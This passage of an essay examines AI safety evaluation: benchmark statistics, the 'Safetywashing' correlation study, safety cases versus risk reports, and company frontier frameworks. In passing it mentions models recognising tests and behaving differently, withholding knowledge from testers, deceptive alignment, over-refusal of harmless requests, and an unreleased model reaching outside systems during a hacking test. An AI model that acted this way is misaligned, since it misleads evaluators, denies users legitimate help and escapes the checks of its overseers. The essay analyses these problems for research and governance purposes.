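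STPA alone can't supply this limit, because its users decide what counts as a loss. All six losses in Mylius's example are losses to the AI company, including lower research productivity and damage to its reputation. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) allows for losses up to human extinction, and investigators have used a related method to study the 2008 financial crisis. An engineer who traces poor record-keeping to slower research has done a competent hazard analysis but has found a productivity problem. To find a safety problem, the engineer must trace the poor record-keeping to harm, and people who disagree about which harms count as safety harms will also disagree about whether the analysis is safety work.

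Links to hazards are also easy to invent. For example, a good canteen makes engineers more alert, and alert engineers miss fewer hazards. A useful criterion is whether the work enforces a constraint that someone could break, such as "No test starts until someone has confirmed that it cannot reach the internet." If that check fails, the test doesn't start. The canteen doesn't meet this criterion, because nobody can say what problem with a meal would have to stop a car from being sold.

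Like Habli's definition of AI safety, this test works best when a system has a definite purpose. As Bloomfield and Rushby note, people use general-purpose models for almost any task done at a computer, so version control for such a model may be relevant to hazards that nobody has listed.

The 2026 tests were like this. Anthropic observed that an environment can look low-risk because all its targets are fictional. An engineer who had checked the connection in June only for tidiness would have prevented harm without doing safety work, like the contractor who corrected labels for a benchmark score.

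## When does testing an AI model count as safety work?

A company that tests a new chatbot may be looking for dangers, checking that the product works, or collecting scores to advertise. People call all of this evaluation, and companies often call it safety work. Testing doesn't change the model, so it makes nobody safer unless someone acts on the result. The test also has to measure something relevant to harm, and many so-called safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is.

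### What people do under the name "evaluation"

Take a chatbot that might help someone make a biological weapon. Its developer could do at least six different things that go by the name of evaluation:

| Activity | What testers want to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability measurement | How well the model does a task | Counting the graduate-level biology questions it gets right |
| Dangerous-capability test | The most harm it could help with if nothing held it back | Experts get all the help they can from a version without safeguards |
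| Adversarial testing, or red-teaming | Whether someone can get round the safeguards | Testers disguise a forbidden request as part of a story |
| Uplift study | Whether people do better with the model than without it | One group has the model, another has only a search engine, and both attempt the same laboratory steps |
| System test | How the finished product behaves | Testers use the chatbot as sold, with its web search and filters |
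| Monitoring in use | What is going wrong now | Staff review conversations that software has flagged |

The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, treats tests with a model's safeguards off separately from tests with them on. Developers need both, because a chatbot that answers few biology questions with its safeguards on may lack the knowledge or may be refusing, and the difference matters if someone steals the model and removes the safeguards. Red-teaming is good at finding weaknesses but poor at showing how common they are, so the Forum describes it as a way to identify risks that testers can then measure more systematically.

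A good test result for a model doesn't necessarily apply to the product that uses it. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, give the example of a network that recognises objects for a self-parking car. The car also has to steer precisely and avoid obstacles, and a test of the network covers neither. Monitoring covers real use, but it finds many failures only after they have happened.

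### The same words in three professions

Xia and colleagues wrote their framework partly because AI researchers, software engineers and policy makers use the same words differently. When AI researchers "validate" a model, they check a newly trained version on data set aside for that purpose. They then "test" it on separate data to see how well it handles new examples. To an engineer, validation means checking whether a system meets its users' needs. An engineer who is told that the network in an emergency brake has passed validation could therefore wrongly conclude that somebody has checked whether the brake suits drivers.

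Policy makers care mostly about risks and effects on people and society. An official who hears that a company has evaluated its chatbot may assume that someone considered who could get hurt, even if the company only measured how many questions the chatbot answered correctly.

Xia and colleagues propose common definitions. They define evaluation as any assessment against specific criteria, whether or not anyone runs the system, and testing as the part of evaluation that involves running it. Under their definitions, risk assessment covers the likelihood and severity of harmful events, and impact assessment covers wider and longer-term effects.

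The profession has not settled on a definition of "evaluation". NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of institutes in nine countries and the European Union, defines an evaluation as a set of tasks presented to a model, and notes that others call this a benchmark. An expert who reads through a system's design looking for hazards is evaluating it under Xia and colleagues' definition but not under the network's.

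### What 10,000 clean trials can support

Suppose testers send the chatbot 10,000 dangerous requests and record a refusal every time. People might draw any of these conclusions, from the weakest to the strongest:

- Nobody saw a failure.
- The chatbot rarely fails on requests like these.
- It rarely fails in real use.
- The risk of harm is acceptable.
- It cannot fail.

A test that finds no failures is only as reliable as the grader's ability to detect them. Another AI model often does the grading, and NAAIMES wants evaluators to compare such grades with human judgements on a representative sample. If a grader notices only half of all failures, 10,000 trials with no observed failures provide about as much evidence as 5,000 trials with a grader that notices every failure.

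With a perfect grader, the 3/t bound applies again, with t counting trials instead of hours. If the chatbot's failures are independent of one another, 10,000 clean trials rule out any failure rate above 3/10,000, or 0.03%, with 95% confidence. If the chatbot receives a million such requests a month, a rate of 0.03% would mean 300 failures a month. The independence condition is easy to break. If the testers wrote 100 requests and reworded each one 100 times, and the chatbot treats all versions of a request alike, the 10,000 trials count as only 100 and the bound rises to about 3%.

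The bound applies to real use only if the testers draw their requests from the same mix that real users send. Suppose 1% of real dangerous requests use a trick that works half the time, and the testers didn't know about it. The real failure rate is then at least 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5%, nearly 17 times the upper limit that the testers correctly calculated for their own requests. The mix also changes, because people who want forbidden answers look for tricks that work and share them. Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, which makes trials without failures even weaker evidence about real use.

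A low failure rate doesn't show that the risk is acceptable, because risk also depends on how often people make each kind of request and how much harm an answer does. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 relied mainly or wholly on pass or failure rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

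One suggested remedy is to multiply a model's failure rate on a benchmark by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate or toxic language. In real use, about 0.05% of requests were about self-harm and 0.14% involved hate or toxic language. Multiplying gives roughly 1 and 7 unrefused requests per 100,000, so a twofold difference on the benchmark becomes a sixfold difference in use. The calculation leaves out severity, and one bad answer about self-harm could do more damage than seven hateful or toxic ones.

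No number of trials can show that failure is impossible. Showing that takes a proof or a physical limit on what the system can do. For example, a chatbot with no connection to an email server can't send an email, whatever its training, and establishing this doesn't take repeated trials.

### The "Safetywashing" study

All this assumes that the test measures something relevant to safety. In *Safetywashing*, Scholl (2022) proposed that word, modelled on "greenwashing", for misleadingly presenting a project as helping with AI alignment. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the same main title for the first large study of whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general capability. If a benchmark ranks models in almost the same order as tests of general capability do, a company can raise its "safety" score just by training a bigger model.

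They took 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, such as school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, and gave each model a single capability score. They could have averaged the 12 results, but instead used principal component analysis, which finds the weights that spread the models out as much as possible. If z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's results, rescaled so that every test has the same average and spread, and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights, then

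capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂.

This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results. Ren and colleagues then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark, adjusting the benchmarks so that higher always meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, −100% means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated. Ren and colleagues called any correlation below 40% low. For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

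| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people have written to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
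| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half the benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability among models of 2024. More capable models scored better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model knows what is ethical, but not on MACHIAVELLI, which tests whether it behaves ethically. A company could therefore make itself look responsible by publishing its ETHICS score and omitting its MACHIAVELLI score.

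How a test is scored can matter as much as its topic. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration across language models. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while RMS calibration error had only a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score adds the calibration error to a second term that shrinks as a model gets more answers right. A more accurate model can therefore get a better Brier score without being better calibrated.

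Ren and colleagues propose that, within machine learning, AI safety should mean research goals that are "empirically separable" from general advances in capability. They recommend reporting how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with capability, and they say developers should not claim to have made a model safer unless its safety has improved out of proportion to its capabilities. They acknowledge that a low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good. For example, a benchmark that counted the commas in a model's answers might have a correlation near zero without measuring safety.

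In practice, Ren and colleagues' criterion is that greater capability alone must not be enough to improve the result, so "separable" is not quite the right word either. The weapons benchmark has a −87.5% correlation with capability, which makes its scores even more predictable from capability than ETHICS scores are. Ren and colleagues still consider it hard to misuse, because making a model more capable lowers its score.

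### What later studies found

A correlation across models depends on which models are in the sample. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so capability and safety scores could rise together without one causing the other. Correlations can also change as models improve. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), an essay about the study by some of its researchers, notes that TruthfulQA seemed less closely tied to scale among weaker models.

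The closest thing to a replication is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which had a broader scope. It ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and analysed the 48 that gave usable results. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other, which partly supports Ren and colleagues. Refusal benchmarks were a notable exception and measured something distinct. Models that did better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse at answering harmless ones.

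Desai and colleagues also show how a test of bias can end up measuring reasoning. In one question from a benchmark called BBQ, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to identify who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings for accuracy on BBQ were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests, yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for new models.

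Capability and safety are more clearly distinct in agents, which act as well as answer. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight models on operating a phone. Their general skill had a correlation of 0.91 with doing anything relevant at a risky moment (1 would be a perfect match), but only 0.24 with choosing the safe action once they did something relevant. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models tend to do rather than what they can do, found a correlation of about 0.10 between general quality and safety. However, *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tested models on long computer tasks, found that stronger models were generally safer, though not reliably safe.

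A model can also appear safe because it isn't capable enough to complete a harmful task. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) compared agent-safety benchmarks on models from 2024 and 2025. The small model Llama-3.1-8B scored best of 18 models on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. On R-Judge, which tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions, the same model recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless.

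R-Judge's main score, F1, gives no direct credit for recognising a harmless record, and about 52.7% of its records are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would therefore score 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 real models. Wang and colleagues call their analyses exploratory because they planned the later stages after seeing earlier results, but that doesn't affect this comparison, which needs only arithmetic.

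Safety may not be a single property. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that explaining them well required three separate underlying abilities. A single ability explained only 47% of the variation. Together, these studies support Ren and colleagues' advice to check each benchmark, but they give little support to the broader suspicion that safety is the same thing as capability.

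### Properties that improve with capability

Separability from capabilities is an odd way to define safety work because it could exclude essential safety tests. When the neural network in a car's automatic emergency brake gets better at recognising people, the brake becomes more capable and pedestrians become safer. Ren and colleagues found a 97.9% correlation between models' accuracy on ordinary photographs and on unusually difficult ones. If the rate of missed pedestrians is as closely correlated with general accuracy, measuring it would not count as safety work under this definition, yet no safety engineer would approve the brake without that measurement.

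In their essay, adamk and colleagues accept that some safety properties improve with capability, but expect companies to make those improvements anyway. They argue that safety researchers, who have limited time and computing power, should work on the problems that will remain. They focus on benchmarks whose scores researchers try to raise, not on "diagnostic" benchmarks, which check whether a model has reached some threshold.

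This is reasonable advice about where extra research does the most good, but other work can still be relevant to safety. The advice also has a gap, because a correlation describes the order of the models, not how good each one is. Suppose four generations of a network miss 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5% of pedestrians. The correlation with capability is perfect, but if the tolerable limit is 0.1%, the network needs another five generations at the same pace to meet it. Someone has to measure the miss rate to know whether to sell the car now.

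Dangerous-capability tests measure capability on purpose, but they can still be safety work. Suppose a developer decides in advance that if its chatbot can guide a novice through certain laboratory steps, it will not release the chatbot without stronger filters. Running that test is safety work, even if the results correlate perfectly with general capability, because the test addresses a specific hazard and the developer has planned a response. The same test would be marketing if the developer used it to fill a chart in a launch announcement. The correlation would be the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether a test is safety work.

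### The institutes' guidance of 2026

The international network of government institutes that test AI has removed "safety" from its name. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network completed its first best-practice document, guidance on automated evaluation, in 2026.

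The NAAIMES document is written for outside evaluators and is mostly about doing measurement properly. It tells them to decide why they are testing, define exactly what they want to measure, and justify the claim that their benchmark measures it. They should also report how uncertain the results are, keep full records, and check whether the model cheated, for instance by finding the answers online.

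If evaluators adjust their prompts to get a model's best performance, and do so on the same questions they use for the final score, the score will be inflated. The network suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the questions for adjustment and keeping 20–30% for the final run. The drawback is that a smaller final run supports a weaker conclusion. If the testers of the chatbot had split their 10,000 dangerous requests this way, 2,000 to 3,000 would have been left for the final run, and a clean result would have supported a bound of only 0.1% to 0.15%.

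The guidance leaves out red-teaming, agents, uplift studies, tests of what models tend to do, and the interpretation of results. These topics cover most of what connects a measurement to harm, so an evaluator could follow every recommendation and still not know what a clean result implies about safety. The network plans to cover agents next.

Other assessments suggest that even the basics of testing need this attention. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Flying blind into the AI age*, by Osborne and Barez at Oxford (2026), calls for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. Better statistics will help only so far, because, as *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) points out, what counts as safe is a value judgement that depends on the context.

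According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French member of the network recommends that evaluators with limited resources first establish which decision their work will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step. If a company would release its chatbot whatever the score, testing it beforehand can't protect anyone by changing that decision, though publishing a bad result might still warn people who were about to use it.

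## Do safety cases for frontier AI do what safety cases do elsewhere?

To decide whether to release a chatbot, a company needs an argument that connects its test results to a conclusion about risk. Engineers in several dangerous industries write down such arguments in safety cases. Since 2024, researchers and companies have tried to do the same for frontier AI, but some safety engineers think they have adopted the name without much of the method.

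Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Regulations in 1992 extended them to offshore energy installations, and engineers now also write them for military equipment, healthcare, high-rise buildings and cars that use machine learning. The regulator sets a goal, and each operator has to show how its own plant meets it. Aviation's DO-178C instead gives developers a fixed list of objectives. Setting goals suits a technology for which nobody knows the right rules yet, which may be part of its appeal in AI. The operator is supposed to start the safety case when design starts and keep revising it until the system is retired.

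### What goes into a safety case

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, set out the parts in a paper for a 2024 conference on AI companies' safety policies. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, build a case from claims, arguments and evidence, and add "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt any of these. A fragment for the emergency brake's neural network might look like this:

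| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | On country roads, the network misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres |
| Evidence | It missed 50 of 1,000 pedestrians in images the developers had never seen |
| Argument | Those images are a fair sample of what the camera will see, so the miss rate on the road should be similar |
| Assumption | The camera in the car is the same model that took the test images |
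| Defeater | Only 20 of the 1,000 pedestrians wore dark clothes at night |
| Confidence | Very high for images like these, lower for real roads at night |

The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out, because the evidence seems sufficient on its own. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore separate what a team has measured (5% missed in the test) from the useful claim it wants to make (no more than 7% missed on the road). To justify that claim, the team needs a theory of why the test predicts performance on the road. It must also refute each defeater, meaning a reason the argument might be wrong, or accept it as a remaining risk. To try to refute one here, the team could photograph 500 more people in dark clothes.

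Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how well the evidence fits the opposite claim. If a dangerous network would have scored just as well on the test, the score is no reason to believe this one is safe.

### The argument that a model can't do it

Some arguments are stronger than any test, such as the argument that a civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer this argument to a calculation that an explosion is very unlikely, because it holds whatever the operators do. The nearest equivalent in AI is an inability argument. If a model isn't capable enough to help anyone build a weapon, its developer doesn't have to show that safeguards against that use would work.

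Two papers brought safety cases to frontier AI in 2024. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed that developers give a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues urged developers to start writing such cases, share them and commit to using them in release decisions. They also warned that companies and regulators would need enough qualified people to review the cases. In 2025, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute followed with *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety*, which lists open problems, including the basic question of what a safety case's top claim should be.

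The top claim for the chatbot that might help someone make a biological weapon could be that releasing it won't make a novice noticeably more likely to succeed. The developer would list the ways a novice might make the weapon and look for a difficult step they share. The developer would then argue that if the chatbot doesn't help with that step, how well it explains the others doesn't matter. The evidence could come from an uplift study.

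Suppose 8 of 100 novices complete the step with the chatbot, and 7 of 100 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +8 percentage points, so the chatbot could have doubled the true success rate from 7% to 14%. A developer who goes from "the study found no significant uplift" to "the chatbot gives no uplift" has left out the argument that should connect them. The safety case also assumes that the novices got the best out of the chatbot, that it didn't withhold information it could have given, and that nobody will later connect it to better tools.

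Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. Anthropic's policy at the start of 2026 required an "affirmative case" about the risks of misaligned goals once a model could do certain AI research work. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but wrote that ruling it out was getting harder and took more subjective assessments than it liked. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. A developer in that position soon has to argue that its safeguards or the model's character keep the model safe, and both are harder to establish than a lack of skill.

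### What companies commit to in 2026

Google DeepMind (2025) described a safety case as "an assessable argument" that the severe risks from a model's most dangerous capabilities have been reduced to an acceptable level. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), the company writes a safety case when a model reaches a "critical capability level". A model reaches one such level if it can give people with modest resources enough help with a biological or similar weapon to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. An internal governance body must then find the remaining risk acceptable before Google releases the model. Models that greatly speed up AI research also need a safety case and this approval before high-risk uses inside the company. Google doesn't require a safety case to continue developing a model.

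When Google judges the remaining risk, it may consider what other companies' models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and less well protected, releasing Google's adds little danger. But a nuclear operator could hardly defend a reactor by pointing to a less safe one nearby. If every developer reasoned this way, each release could look acceptable even though the total risk was unacceptable.

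Anthropic has moved away from requiring such arguments of itself. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research centre, recounts that the company's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), recommends a "strong argument" that a model won't contribute to catastrophe for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following this recommendation alone, because if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, however, it promises to require the argument and to delay its own work if necessary.

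Anthropic commits unconditionally to producing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the evidence about the company's models, the protections in place, the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify that risk.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, reports on a model's capabilities and on how well its safeguards work inform the decision to release it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called that framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by August OpenAI was preparing another version, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a hacking test.

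At Google and Anthropic, the company that writes the safety argument also decides whether it is good enough, whereas in the nuclear industry a regulator decides. This difference probably matters more than how the documents look.

### The critique from York

Feakins and colleagues published their critique in March 2026. One of them, Ibrahim Habli, is the engineer who extended the classic definition of safety to AI. They point out that both 2024 papers justify safety cases for AI by their use in other industries. That justification holds only if AI developers also use those industries' techniques. If they use none of them, the record of nuclear power and aviation is irrelevant, and developers should call their documents something else.

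The logic is sound, but "none" doesn't describe the AI papers, which state claims explicitly, attach evidence and use the standard diagrams. The record of safety cases in other fields therefore lends them some support. How much depends on which parts of a safety case make it effective, and engineers haven't settled that question for safety cases or for DO-178B.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that safety cases for frontier AI are written too late. Clymer and colleagues apply a safety case to a "deployment window", and most later work also uses safety cases to decide whether to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which engineers test for bird strikes but which are safe to fly because of design decisions made over years. An AI developer makes comparable decisions early on, before a case written at release could influence them. It can remove information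 about weapons from the training data, or reject a design that performs better but reasons in a form people can't read.

Early evidence also makes release tests more convincing, as a careful process does for ordinary software. Suppose a test misses a chatbot's dangerous knowledge one time in five, because the testers asked badly or the chatbot withheld it. A developer who was 50% confident that the chatbot lacked the knowledge would be 83% confident after a test that found none. If records of careful data filtering had already justified 90% confidence, the same result would raise it to 98%.

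The AI researchers don't reject any of this. Clymer and colleagues say their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole lifecycle, and Hilton and colleagues include steps taken during development. Feakins and colleagues think this is too little. They also object that Hilton and colleagues treat "pretraining" as the subject of a separate case and imply that an organisation's culture matters only for weaker systems. They are right that culture matters for more capable systems too. In the hacking tests that reached real companies in 2026, a misunderstanding between two organisations left the internet connection open, and the models involved were among the most capable in existence.

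These are faults in the early examples, not in the method, since a developer can add evidence from development without changing the method. But that evidence may improve safety less than it does in aviation. An AI developer can say what data went into a model but often can't explain why the model can do what it does, the way an engine designer can explain why a fan blade survives a bird strike.

### Hazards and missing arguments

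Feakins and colleagues also find the hazards poorly defined. Clymer and colleagues limit their cases to catastrophes with "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model's having learned the wrong goal is a hazard only once it could kill thousands, and who decides that.

The question confuses the size of a harm with the state that leads to it. A wrong goal can be a hazard in a safety case that covers only catastrophes, just as worn brakes are a hazard in one that covers only deaths. But looking only for the worst outcomes is dangerous in practice. An analyst who had counted only accidents on Britain's railways would have missed almost every time a train passed a red signal. Minor instances of a chatbot pursuing the wrong goal may also be informative.

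Another complaint concerns a template for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. The template rests its claim that the system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. This is another case of the gap between the measured claim and the useful one. If a model fails 50 hacking exercises, someone still has to explain why the problems real attackers face are no easier than those exercises. The error is limited to one document, and adding a few steps to the diagram of the argument could fix it.

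Feakins and colleagues offer their own example, whose top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The two "hazardous events" below it are that the model has capabilities useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that it is deceptively aligned, meaning it only appears to share its developers' aims. For each, the developer has to show what it did during development, at release and afterwards, which covers the whole lifecycle. But Feakins and colleagues define a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, and having a capability isn't an event. Their top claim is also limited to catastrophe, like the top claims they criticise. They take their evidence from published research instead of a real system, so the example offers a better outline without showing whether anyone could fill it in.

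They face a deeper difficulty with risk. If there is even a tiny chance that a model will end human civilisation, the severity seems infinite, and so does the risk. They answer with the British rule that an operator must make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", stopping only when a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. But if the harm counts as infinite, no cost is too high, and the developer must take every possible precaution, including not building the model. The rule works only with a finite figure. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is 8,000 expected deaths, which a regulator could weigh against a cost. But nobody knows how to show that the chance is one in a million rather than one in a thousand.

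### A system with no fixed setting

Bloomfield and Rushby worry that AI assurance will address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the risks it does address, or fail to explain its claims to the public. They compare it with how engineers build something like an autopilot, in eight steps:

1. Describe the environment.
2. State what the system must do.
3. Analyse the hazards.
4. Write safety requirements.
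5. Check that those requirements deal with every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements.
8. Write the safety case that ties all this together.

The first five steps need a known setting, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't have one. The next two need a good understanding of how the system works, which machine learning doesn't provide. A developer can still write the document in step 8 but has much less to put in it.

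This problem is an objection to the method itself, at least for general-purpose models, because more practice at writing safety cases won't remove it. Inability arguments partly avoid it, since if a chatbot can't help with a weapon in any setting, it hardly matters who is using it or what for. Arguments from safeguards do depend on the setting, because a filter on a public website doesn't restrict a stolen copy of the model.

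One remedy they propose is to choose representative uses and take each through all eight steps. Another comes from nuclear engineering, where designers agree on the worst events a plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami, and so cover all the smaller ones. They admit this is harder for AI, whose dangers don't vary along a few scales such as wave height.

Their complaint about the wrong risks concerns the promises AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, which they say focus on malicious users and future systems. They want companies to consider AI that is merely "fairly good" as well. Even without a malicious user, it could put people out of work, do their jobs badly and erode trust in institutions, and a minor harm may become intolerable when a system repeats it on a vast scale. This dispute is about which risks a safety case should cover, and a case can be well argued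 whichever side is right.

### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which works on the risk that AI systems will act against their developers, would rather that companies didn't make safety cases the centre of what they publish. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), he argues that people who set out to show that a model is safe will reason worse about whether it is. The pressure to find the model safe is greater, he says, because the company very likely wouldn't stop if they failed. He proposes risk reports instead, which would collect everything useful for estimating the risk, including incidents, broken commitments, staff interviews and dangers that nobody can rule out. The reports need not reach a verdict, and outside experts without a financial interest would review them.

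Greenblatt takes seriously the counterargument that developers should have to prove their models are safe, and that they can hide unfavourable evidence or avoid looking for it. When evidence is thin, a lack of proof that a model is safe sounds like a reason to stop, whereas a lack of proof that it is dangerous sounds like permission to go on. He agrees that the burden of proof should fall on developers, but he expects companies to respond with bad safety cases and doubts that pointing this out would stop them. He would still let a developer include a safety case in the risk report, where others could criticise it.

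Feakins and colleagues say Greenblatt's position supports theirs, because a proper safety case gathers evidence of risk throughout development. But a team can gather evidence for years and still favour what suits it, so his objection applies to nuclear safety cases too. Engineers have long known about this problem, and call a case that only approves a decision without scrutinising it "paper safety". Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the primary hazards in assurance. They would keep the safety case but make its writers record defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument), alongside "counter-cases" that argue the opposite.

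Safety engineers don't all agree on that answer. Clymer and colleagues suggested reviewing a safety case together with a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. Neither objection shows that reviewing the two together is a bad idea.

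One reader of Greenblatt's post doubted that renaming the document would change much, since staff who keep quiet about extreme dangers in a safety case would probably do the same in a risk report. Researchers could test part of this by giving two groups the same file of test results with ten problems hidden in it, asking one group for a safety case and the other for a risk report, and counting how many problems each one mentions. This would measure how the format affects reasoning, but not the effect of an employer who wants to launch soon.

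Anthropic's Risk Reports are close to what Greenblatt described. Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to publish what it finds. Unlike in his version, the reports must give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and one other official have the final say on whether that assessment is adequate. Anthropic must get a full outside review only if a trust that helps oversee the company asks for one, or if a model can largely automate AI research and the published report leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk themselves.

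## Which research counts as AI safety research, and who decides?

Safety cases and risk reports both rely on research into how AI systems go wrong and how to prevent it. Only about 2% of AI research is about safety, according to *Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. That figure depends on which articles count as safety research, and there is no agreed rule for deciding. For example, a study of how often a hospital's diagnostic software misses a disease could count as safety research, medical research or ordinary quality control.

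People use at least four criteria, often without stating them:

- Aim: research counts if its purpose is to reduce harm from AI.
- Severity: research counts only if it concerns catastrophes, such as human extinction.
- Method: research counts if it applies the techniques of safety engineering, such as hazard analysis, to AI.
- Performance in real conditions: research counts if it helps AI systems do their jobs without bad side effects once people are using them.

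### The argument for aim

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give the fullest defence of the first criterion, which they call the Safety Conception. On this view, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and use of AI systems.

The broad definition sounds too obvious to need defending, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect many safety researchers to say they agree with it. But the concept people think they are using may differ from the one that guides their work. Researchers who accept the broad definition often treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite an influential 2021 paper that defines machine learning safety research as work to make the technology more beneficial, but with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks".

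They therefore ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have. They say a good one should explain why the field's typical projects belong together, and it should help reduce harm from AI.

They think aim explains the field better than severity or method does. Much typical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, such as checking whether small changes to an image can fool a network. These experiments aren't specific to catastrophes, so the severity criterion would exclude many of them. The method criterion would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would have reason to seek power, because engineering methods can't settle that question. Aim covers both kinds of work and also draws attention to shared causes. For example, language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training text contained both kinds of material.

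Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that defining AI safety research by the aim of reducing harm from AI would also help reduce it. They compare three imaginary research communities. In the first, researchers rank projects by how much they should reduce harm from AI, and politicians consult whoever knows most about reducing it. The other two work the same way, except that one considers only catastrophes and the other only engineering. Those two will pass over some useful projects and experts, so they should prevent less harm.

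That comparison is a good argument for funding whatever works, but it gives little reason to classify research by its purpose. The first community does well because Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe it as choosing projects by their expected effect, which can differ from their aim. A project can aim to reduce harm and have no chance of doing so. A contractor who corrects image labels to win a benchmark may also save lives without meaning to.

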